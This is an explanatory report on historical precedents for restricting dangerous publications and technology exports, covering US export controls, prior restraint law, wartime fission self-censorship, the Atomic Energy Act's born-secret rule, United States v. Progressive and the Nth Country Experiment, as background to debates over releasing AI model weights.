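# Precedents for restricting dangerous publications and technology exports

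## What tools exist for restricting knowledge and technology, and what counts as success?

Governments, journals and scientists use rules, orders and customs to try to keep information and equipment from people who might do harm with them. Since the late 1930s, these restrictions have covered research on nuclear fission, hydrogen bomb designs, encryption software, an altered flu virus, software flaws, satellites and 3D-printable guns. Some of these are much harder to restrict than others. A government that builds a bomb can classify the design and choose who sees it, but once somebody posts a file on a public website, people around the world can copy it within minutes, and officials can't be sure of finding every copy.

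Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, they are enough to run it. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers or let anyone download them. People who debate the release of weights cite older cases because there are few close precedents. For example, after the US government used an export order in June 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models, the digital-rights group EFF cited its 1990s fight over encryption software.

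### The tools, from weakest to strongest

Eight tools recur in these cases. The table ranks them roughly by how hard they are for an unwilling person to evade. A tool that is harder to evade doesn't necessarily keep a secret better. For example, a physicist who tells nobody about a result may protect it better than a judge who issues an order after the first copies have gone out.

| Tool | Who decides | Whom it binds | When it acts |
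|---|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship | The scientist or firm with the discovery | Only themselves | Before any outsider knows |
| Journal or peer review | Editors, with advice from referees | Authors who want to appear in that journal | Between submission and publication |
| Funding conditions | The agency or foundation that pays | Whoever accepts the money | From the award onwards |
| Contracts | The parties | Those who sign | From signature, with a lawsuit after a breach |
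| Export licences | A government department | Anyone under its jurisdiction who wants to transfer the item | Before the transfer |
| Classification | Officials with authority to classify | Mainly people with authorised access | From the moment of the decision |
| Criminal law | The legislature, then prosecutors and courts | Everyone within the law's reach | After the act, though the threat works earlier |
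| Prior restraint | A judge or a licensing official | The publisher, or everyone who needs the licence | Before publication |

The first four tools rest on consent. An author whom one journal rejects can try another, and a researcher can refuse a grant. But consent can be legally binding once given. Guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) describes a scientist whose Department of Energy grant requires clearance before publication. The export rules do not cover the paper, but a scientist who publishes without that clearance may face administrative, civil or criminal sanctions under other laws.

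Classification mainly controls people to whom the government has given access. Open Casebook's *Prior Restraints*, a law-school reader, retells the best-known American example. In 1969 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, began photocopying a 7,000-page top-secret history of US decisions on Vietnam that he kept in his office safe. Secrecy rules bound Ellsberg, but the newspapers that later received his copies had no clearance and had made no promises to the government. To stop them, the government went to court for a prior restraint, which is an official order or licence rule that blocks publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards.

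An export licence normally concerns goods, but when a text or computer program needs one, the licensing rule can itself work as a prior restraint.

### The two US export systems

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge can go to a foreign country or person. The United States runs two such systems. The State Department licenses military items on the Munitions List, such as fighter aircraft, under the arms regulations known as ITAR. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses dual-use items, such as computer chips, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Dual-use items have civilian uses as well as harmful or military ones. Exporters have to search the Munitions List before the Commerce list, as Lehigh University tells its researchers.

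The border between the two is partly a matter of policy. Commerce also licenses certain military items, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reports that in 2020 State transferred to Commerce most of its control of non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms up to .50 calibre. The wider reform aimed to leave State with the items that give the country a critical military or intelligence advantage.

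Both systems cover knowledge as well as hardware. Under the arms regulations, "technical data" includes blueprints, drawings, photographs, plans and instructions, though the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

Knowledge can also count as an export without crossing a border. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. In an example from New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, passing infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States may count as sending it to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), "home country" means the person's most recent country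 of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule covers source code, which programmers read and write, but not object code, which machines run. It does not apply to permanent US residents or certain protected persons, such as refugees. An employer who needs a licence must apply separately for each person, with a passport, a résumé that explains any gaps, and a plan for keeping the technology from colleagues who lack permission.

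The largest gap in the Commerce controls is a deliberate exclusion for most information and software that is already public. The current text of the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, counts unclassified technology or software as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it further, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. An engineer may therefore need a licence to email an unpublished controlled design to a colleague abroad, but generally doesn't need one to forward a design from an open website. A manuscript sent to a journal also counts as published if the author intends it to become public. Some published encryption software is still controlled, as are files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver.

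The system therefore restricts most heavily what an owner keeps private and largely exempts what the owner makes public. The reason is partly constitutional. An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes the exclusion as a way of writing First Amendment values of free access to information into export law.

### The constitutional minimum

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and the press, and American courts have long treated prior restraint as the worst kind of interference with those freedoms. The founding case is Near v. Minnesota (1931). Officials had used a state law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodicals to close *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis paper that accused the police chief of illicit relations with gangsters. The Supreme Court struck the law down. Libel suits could still follow publication, but the state could not silence the paper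 beforehand. Chief Justice Hughes allowed for exceptional cases, such as a wartime government stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop transports, and his example has shaped the argument over prior restraint ever since.

Forty years later, Ellsberg's photocopies tested the exception. *The New York Times* began its series on 13 June 1971, and within days a federal judge ordered it to stop. *The Washington Post* then started its own series from another set of copies. The government sued the *Post* as well, but Ellsberg kept giving copies to newspapers, eventually nearly two dozen. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the press. Its short unsigned opinion held that there is a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint, and that the government had not met its burden of justifying this one.

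The opinion did not say what would meet that burden, and the justices who voted together disagreed about it. Justice Brennan wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something on the scale of a lost troopship. Justice White had examined the most sensitive documents and was sure that releasing them would do substantial damage. He still voted for the newspapers, largely because Congress had passed no law authorising such an injunction, but warned that they might face criminal charges for what they printed. That reasoning left open the possibility of a restraint based on a statute, which the government sought in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

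Standing licensing schemes for speech must also meet three procedural tests, which FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment* draws from a case about film licences. The government must carry the burden of proof in court, the restraint may last only for a specified brief period, and a judge must be able to review it promptly.

Prior restraint concerns the timing of a rule. A separate body of doctrine asks what the rule is aimed at, and sets the level of scrutiny, meaning how good the government's justification has to be. The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025) restates both main levels:

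- Strict scrutiny applies to laws that target speech for its content. They are presumptively unconstitutional, and the government must prove that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws. They stand if they advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and do not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

In that case the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the video platform or see it shut out of the United States. The law's stated purpose was to keep the data of 170 million American users from China. Because that purpose had nothing to do with what anyone said in the videos, intermediate scrutiny was enough. The Court also gave the government's judgment on national security "substantial respect". The level of scrutiny therefore depends largely on how a court describes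 a restriction. A court is more likely to see a rule about content in a ban on instructions because of what they teach readers than in a limit on a device because of what it does.

### What a restriction can achieve, and what it can cost

Complete prevention, where nobody else ever gets the knowledge or technology, is the most ambitious goal and probably the rarest result. A restriction may also delay others, or make the technology harder to get, so that a rival needs more money, more skill or a riskier supplier. It may reduce the number of holders, which matters when the danger comes from individuals or small groups rather than one well-funded state. And it may give defenders time to prepare, as when a software maker repairs a flaw before attackers learn of it. This differs from delay alone, which only postpones the harm if nobody prepares.

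In 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling defined export controls as a means of reducing another country's military strength by enough to justify what they cost the country that imposes them (quoted in Merton, *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*). This test suits two rival states better than cases where the feared user is unknown, or where the people harmed are scientists who never hear of a useful result.

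Critics of secrecy in science usually point first to lost research, but lost trade is easier to measure. Merton reports that after Congress tightened controls on satellites in a 1999 law, the US share of the world's commercial satellite market was 25 per cent in 2005, down from 73 per cent in 1995. The controls probably caused some of the decline, but the comparison starts four years before the law, so it can't show how much. Restrictions can also weaken defence, because a rule that hides a flaw from attackers also hides it from people who could protect themselves.

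Officials can also abuse the power to restrict. *The Saturday Press* had attacked the local officials whom the law would have shielded, and Justice Douglas wrote in 1971 that the First Amendment's main purpose was to stop governments from suppressing embarrassing information. More recently, the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected to the June 2026 order partly because the government had applied export law to a disfavoured firm without published criteria.

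### Why success is hard to measure

The effect of a restriction is how much it delays a rival in getting a technology. Nobody can observe that delay directly, because it depends on when the rival would have got the technology without the rule. In 1986 the CIA estimated that Soviet semiconductor makers trailed American ones by eight to nine years, but it judged export controls only "possibly" a factor and put more blame on Soviet management, as Merton recounts. Photocopiers offer a rough check, because the Soviet Union lagged in using them even though the West sold them to it. Years after Xerox had supplied 4,000 machines, a 1975 survey found many of them idle and 85 per cent of design offices still copying drawings by hand.

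Governments have also been slow to check whether their controls work. GAO's *Export Controls* (2006) found that the Commerce Department had not systematically evaluated its dual-use system. The department has since built a framework for doing so. Coyne's *Measuring Effectiveness and the Evidence Act*, a set of slides from the department with data to January 2025, describes the framework and its difficulties. After a control on cooling systems for quantum computers took effect, exports to China in the relevant customs category fell by 31.8 per cent, but the category also includes parts for refrigerators and freezers, and the department called the data inconclusive.

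Another slide shows that China's monthly imports from Malaysia in a category that includes servers with advanced chips rose from $33.6 million in November 2023 to $405 million in December 2024, after the United States had tightened its chip controls. The increase suggests evasion and fits press reports of smuggling through third countries, but it doesn't show how many of the servers held controlled chips or how many more China would have bought in an open market.

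Secrecy also biases the record, because successful restrictions are harder to find than failed ones. A scientist who stays silent leaves no paper. The Commerce Department often imposes licence requirements by private letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, and does not publish the letters. Justice White noticed the same problem in 1971. If the government had won, the documents would have stayed sealed, and later courts could not have learned from the decision what kind of material justified a ban. Newspapers and law reports record the failures, so any collection of famous cases probably contains too many of them. Outsiders also cannot check an official's claim of a hidden success.

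## Can scientists keep a discovery quiet among themselves?

In 1939 and again in 1940, physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission out of print, though no government had ordered them to. The first attempt failed within weeks, but the second held in the United States until the end of the war.

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that neutrons could split uranium. If each split releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power an electricity plant or a bomb. At the start of 1939 nobody knew whether uranium could sustain such a reaction.

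### The first attempt, 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had no job at the time, had worried about chain reactions for more than five years. Weart (1976) reconstructed his campaign from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*. Szilard patented the idea in England and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he then had in mind. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard had wanted the secret patent mainly to interest British officials, which it failed to do.

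Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that a bomb might be possible, that physicists might need to stop publishing, and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. The Paris group could reasonably conclude that Szilard was acting alone and that Fermi would publish first if they waited. No cable came for weeks. In mid-March Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that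 fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. When the French paper arrived, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. He also expected the French to agree to withhold their results too, since otherwise the Americans could read French results while keeping their own private.

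On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban a full scheme. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr, visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but agreed to the plan. A competing group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also agreed, and Szilard's circle brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*.

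The French refused in the first week of April. They thought a bomb was many years away but nuclear power was not, and they needed to publish first to win money for it. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics community. Even if everyone did, the group expected copies of the private papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

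Science Service, an American news agency, made things worse by wrongly reporting that the Carnegie group had already announced the French result. That group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled a correction, but Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Columbia released its own papers. The French result led George Thomson to warn the British government, and German physicists wrote to the education ministry and the war office in Berlin. Both countries then started official research programmes.

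Weart thinks the pact came "within an inch of success", but how much it would have achieved is less clear. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) describe the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939. According to Weart, physicists in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had each worked out by early 1940, without publishing it, that a reactor was feasible given the right materials. Complete silence about neutrons might therefore have delayed the German programme by months, but probably not by years.

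### Breit's committee, 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own reactor calculations from publication. He also asked Lyman Briggs, the chair of a new government committee on uranium, for help with secrecy, and suggested a fund to compensate young physicists who gave up credit for a discovery. In April an admiral who attended the committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

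Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin found a way for scientists to keep discoveries quiet, which was to have a committee review papers before publication. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and he used his place in its National Research Council to propose the committee. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the official history of the bomb project, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June.

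According to Smyth, an editor who had doubts about a paper sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through the chairman of the parent committee, which covered every field of possible military interest. Breit usually passed the paper to his uranium subcommittee, whose other members were Briggs, Jesse Beams, George Pegram, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner, and then told the editor its decision. The subcommittee cleared harmless papers for publication and withheld sensitive ones, circulating them only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

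Szilard's informal efforts had already kept two important results from being published that spring. One was a measurement by Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This meant that graphite, a common form of carbon, might work as a moderator, the material most reactor designs need to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper, but he withheld it after Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to.

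The other was a paper that Louis Turner of Princeton sent to Szilard in late May. Turner predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner did not realise he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard implied in his reply that there was an official effort to withhold such papers, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

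Neither man stopped a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, which the journal printed on 15 June. Working at Berkeley, they had produced element 93, neptunium, the first step in the process that Turner had predicted, but they had not connected their work with fission. A voluntary system depends on somebody recognising that a result is sensitive, and here neither the authors nor the editor did. Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped Breit win agreement for his plan. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

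Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled what Americans published on fission. Smyth calls the arrangement very successful. He was writing for the government that had built the bomb, but the journal's own files support him. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) describes a list of 18 withheld papers that Tate drew up in March 1946. Two of them, which the journal had received in early 1941, were on the discovery of plutonium. The first, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), appeared with a note that it had been sent in January 1941 and "was voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war", according to its catalogue entry. The discoverers still received credit for their work, with Glenn Seaborg and McMillan sharing a Nobel Prize in 1951.

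### Why the second attempt held

In 1939 each laboratory gained by publishing first, and staying silent was useful only if all the others did the same, so one refusal was enough to end the pact. Once the French had published, the Columbia group would have lost credit by waiting and protected very little.

Breit's plan did not need French cooperation because European scientists at war had already stopped publishing. It had to cover only the United States, where nearly all important physics papers passed through Tate's office. Breit could therefore rely on a few editors to hold papers back, instead of needing every laboratory to do so, as Szilard had. Breit also wrote as the head of an Academy subcommittee, whereas the French had taken Szilard's first letter for a personal venture. Weart suggests that the French might have found Szilard's scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American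 had written to them.

The war probably mattered more than the design of the committee. German troops were defeating France while Breit wrote his letters, and most physicists feared the same enemy. Cryptographers who later tried voluntary review had no such common threat. Smyth notes that most American physicists soon went into military research of some kind, and that the number of papers for review fell almost to zero. The physicists' new employers had their own secrecy rules, so the committee wasn't solely responsible for the silence after 1941.

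Wellerstein describes control over secrecy passing gradually, between 1939 and 1943, from individuals who censored themselves to journals, then to civilian officials and finally to the Army. He calls Szilard's first campaign a "modest" success. He thinks it mattered mostly because it made physicists think about security and led to lasting institutions of secrecy.

### Did the graphite secret hold Germany back?

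In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that even the best carbon available would absorb too many neutrons. The German project turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart argued in 1976 that the Germans might have returned to graphite if Fermi had published his figure for carbon, and that this might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

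Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) give good reasons to doubt this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They translated the German reports and recalculated both countries' data with modern values. Fermi's figure was 3.0 millibarns (a measure of how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron). Werner Heisenberg had predicted exactly this value in 1939, and Bothe had set out to check it. Fermi very likely got 3.0 only because of experimental errors, since his graphite was not pure enough to give such a low result. American physicists repeated the measurement in 1942 and got 4.9 millibarns.

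Germany's main problem was its graphite, which contained more boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, than any graphite Fermi considered using. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, detected the boron a few months after Bothe's test, and the German army knew of the impurity when it reviewed the project in February 1942. The reviewers still rejected graphite because they thought it practically impossible to make carbon any purer. The best raw material was petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and Germany's imports of it from America had stopped in January 1940. American physicists, who succeeded, had an unusually clean coke from Pennsylvania and the highest priority in the war economy.

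If Fermi had published, Bothe would have had a reason to suspect his sample rather than Heisenberg's theory. But Hanle supplied much the same reason within months, and the army still decided against graphite, so the secrecy probably did Germany little harm. Grace came to a similar conclusion about the whole campaign in a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

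Keeping the American figure secret may also have misled friendly scientists. British physicists followed French colleagues who had escaped to England in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice, and Weart thinks the figure could have changed their minds.

### How Flerov read the silence

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any neutron hitting them. No American responded. Igor Golovin, a biographer of the Soviet bomb project's leader, later said that this silence helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were developing a bomb, according to a quotation given by the bookseller Ptak.

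In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume. According to Scientific Russia's short biographical note, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after spies had confirmed the Western work.

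Flerov was right, but his letter probably did not decide the matter. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* traces the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports that arrived shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. The Wilson Center, whose archive holds documents from the Soviet project, credits both scientists and spies for the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943. Soviet physicists had also learned a lot before the journals stopped publishing this research. In 1941, the physicist V.A. Maslov argued for military work on atomic energy, basing his case on recent papers, most of which had appeared abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

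Even readers without Flerov's training could notice the gap. During the war, TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had so little new research to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. Editors could have hidden the change only by filling the pages with harmless fission papers, and most of the physicists who might have written them were already doing war work.

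## Can a government keep weapon designs secret?

The Manhattan Project, the Army programme that built the first atomic bombs, replaced the physicists' voluntary silence with military secrecy rules. In August 1945 President Truman said that the government would normally publish such research, but would withhold the technical processes of production for now. *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy* reproduces his statement. Congress then had to decide how much secrecy to keep in peacetime.

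### The Atomic Energy Acts

Many Manhattan Project scientists told Congress there was no secret to keep, because physicists had published the basic science before the war and any country with good scientists and enough money could discover the rest. They expected secrecy to slow American research without stopping the Soviet Union. In *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*, Wellerstein (2022) describes how their lobbying defeated a War Department bill that would have let a new Atomic Energy Commission write its own secrecy rules. Senator Brien McMahon's replacement bill at first required almost no secrecy, leaving the underlying science open and protecting only the details of specific military applications.

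Early in 1946 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. McMahon's committee then rewrote the atomic energy bill, adding a harsh secrecy clause in April, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a timeline on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data. Congress also acted because it doubted whether the Espionage Act was adequate and could not find a workable line between basic science and technology, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*.

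The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Anything that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most other government secrets are classified only after an official decides they need protection. Lawyers and officials call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified".

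McMahon wanted wide secrecy but feared that the Commission would keep extending it. Congress therefore made the definition as broad as it could and allowed the Commission only to release information from it. McMahon said the Commission "can only reduce—it can not enlarge—the scope of the crime".

The definition also covers ideas the government has never owned. A physicist who works out a weapon design at home from library books has created Restricted Data and may break the law by showing it to a friend. But Energy Department officials told Congress in 1980 that no statute forbids possessing such a design, and that they could not require private citizens to submit their work for clearance (House Committee on Government Operations, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, 1980).

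The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the born-secret rule and added "design" to the definition of Restricted Data. It also made release easier, because Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. Under the old law, the Commission could release data only if publication would not "adversely affect" national security. The new law allowed release if it posed no "undue risk", so officials could accept some danger in return for a benefit.

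Two other provisions affect publishers. One makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The other lets the government ask a court for an injunction before the disclosure happens. Justice White had found no statute authorizing such an injunction in the government's 1971 case against the newspapers.

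In practice the government has mostly relied on requests. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies, as Quist recounts. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on uranium centrifuges when the Commission asked them to. Prosecutors have found the Espionage Act sufficient in spy cases.

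The government rarely makes formal claims over private ideas. Rules from 1998 require the Energy Secretary or Deputy Secretary to make each claim personally and in writing. The first claim under those rules came in 2001 and covered parts of a laser process for separating isotopes. An official told Secrecy News of at least one other case, involving a similar technology.

### United States v. Progressive

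Howard Morland, a freelance writer and anti-war activist, wanted to show that secrecy around the hydrogen bomb kept citizens out of a debate they had a right to join. He had no security clearance. Writing for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, he pieced together an account of how the bomb worked from unclassified publications and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees.

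On 27 February 1979 the magazine's managing editor sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued with President Carter's approval. According to Wellerstein, the government's lawyers saw the case as a way to test the limits of free speech after the Pentagon Papers, since it was hard to think of a stronger candidate for restraint than a hydrogen bomb design.

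*‘Born Classified’*, a column by the press lawyer Goodale (1979), pointed out that under the government's new theory, it had only to show that the article met the statutory definition and that the magazine had the required knowledge. It did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

The government supported its case with sworn statements. Bethe, whose article the Commission had cut in 1950, said that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in Morland's manuscript. He did not believe that scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. The Secretaries of State and Defense said that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread. The magazine answered that any diligent reader could find the same material. Government lawyers conceded that some of it was public, but argued that the danger came from bringing certain concepts together for the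 first time.

Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He gave weight to Morland's skill in asking the right questions and recognising which facts mattered. He thought the article might save a medium-sized country from pursuing dead ends, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and a team of skilled scientists. Only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American test, and Warren thought even delaying another country could matter.

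Judge Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers mainly because those documents were historical and because Congress had passed a law authorising an injunction in this case. He reasoned that a wrong ruling against *The Progressive* would infringe its First Amendment rights, but later judges could correct it. A wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this a "disparity of risk" and placed the article within the exception for troop movements in *Near v. Minnesota*.

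This comparison is the weakest part of the opinion. Warren compared the worst outcomes on each side without estimating how likely either was. A judge using that method could suppress almost any technical writing on nuclear weapons. His finding about public sources was more specific, and within months it was in doubt.

The government's own filings caused part of the damage. The Energy Department normally refuses to say whether published accounts of weapon design are accurate. But the Secretary of Defense swore in a public affidavit that Morland had the general principles right, and a department consultant swore that the article went far beyond earlier publications. The House Committee on Government Operations called the release of these statements a serious breach of security.

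In April four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn asking for an investigation. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, their letter identified published sources that revealed the secret. The department classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. In May Dimitri Rotow, a researcher helping the defence, found reports on hydrogen weapons on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first bombs. Officials had declassified them by mistake. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused in a classified opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read.

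Charles Hansen, a private citizen who collected information about nuclear weapons, then set out his own reconstruction of the design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. The government sued a student newspaper publisher in Berkeley to stop it from printing the contents, but another newspaper, in Madison, Wisconsin, published the letter in September. The government then gave up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

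### What the case left open

Warren held that the Act applied to magazines and was neither too vague nor too broad. He did not directly address whether the government may claim an idea that a private citizen has worked out alone. No higher court reviewed his ruling, and the House committee considered its value as a precedent unclear. Wellerstein writes that the appeals judges seemed inclined to think the born-secret rule might be unconstitutional, and that the government found an excuse to end the case before they could rule. One trial judge was willing to enforce the Act against a magazine, but the case is weak evidence that the Supreme Court would agree.

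Wellerstein also thinks the case showed how hard it is to prove that publishing a weapon design would cause harm. Many uncertain steps lie between a drawing in a magazine and a future nuclear attack, so a court that requires direct and immediate harm may not be persuaded.

The Energy Department told Congress in 1980 that the law had worked, because judges had enforced it before a third party published. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that the law had suppressed nothing, and suggested that the threat of using it was worth more than the law itself. A department lawyer conceded that this "may very well be true". Later practice fits McCloskey's view. When the physicist Kenneth Ford wrote a history of the hydrogen bomb, reviewers asked him for extensive changes but did not try to force him to make them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government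 Objections*. News of the dispute helped make the book a bestseller in its field.

### How the secrets eroded

The government itself made the first large disclosure when it released the Smyth Report, the official history of the bomb project, days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The report explained the physics and the organisation of the project but left out much of the engineering. Groves wrote in the foreword that it contained all the information that was safe to release, and warned of severe penalties for disclosing more. Scientists learned from the report what they could discuss, and foreign governments learned which general approaches had worked. Quist notes that officials had thought little about the principles of declassification before this period. Under the looser test of 1954, they released much more, mostly for the nuclear power industry.

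Ten years later, managers at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, tried to find out how much protection the remaining secrecy gave. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts had begun to worry that some "Nth country" would follow. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear explosive that would give a small nation real influence abroad. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

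The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had all received their doctorates in 1964, in areas such as radioactive decay, solid-state physics and liquid helium, and none had designed weapons. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) sets out the rules. The physicists could read only unclassified literature. They could ask laboratory staff for calculations and experiments, but the staff could use only openly available techniques and could not volunteer advice. All communication with the supervising committee was in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. The physicists needed security clearances because any design they produced would be Restricted Data.

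The managers had planned for one year, but the work took nearly three. It used about three person-years, almost half of which went into the final report and other paperwork. In April 1967 the laboratory gave the designers the results of a hypothetical test, and the committee gave them a cake that read "Welcome to the Club".

Officials described the experiment as a success. The National Security Archive (2025) reports that a State Department notice called the design "workable", and that Dobson later recalled a senior designer telling him the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) is more sceptical. Censors have removed the technical evaluation, but the surviving fragments show that the laboratory's reviewers disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers and thought their confidence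 in the yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, though he calls this a hunch.

The surviving documents suggest that three able physicists could reach a design that professionals took seriously, but nobody outside the government can tell how well it would have worked. The laboratory placed the three in the top quarter of American physics doctorates, and its representative doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Unlike the wartime designers at Los Alamos, they had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible, which no classification rule could have kept from them after Hiroshima.

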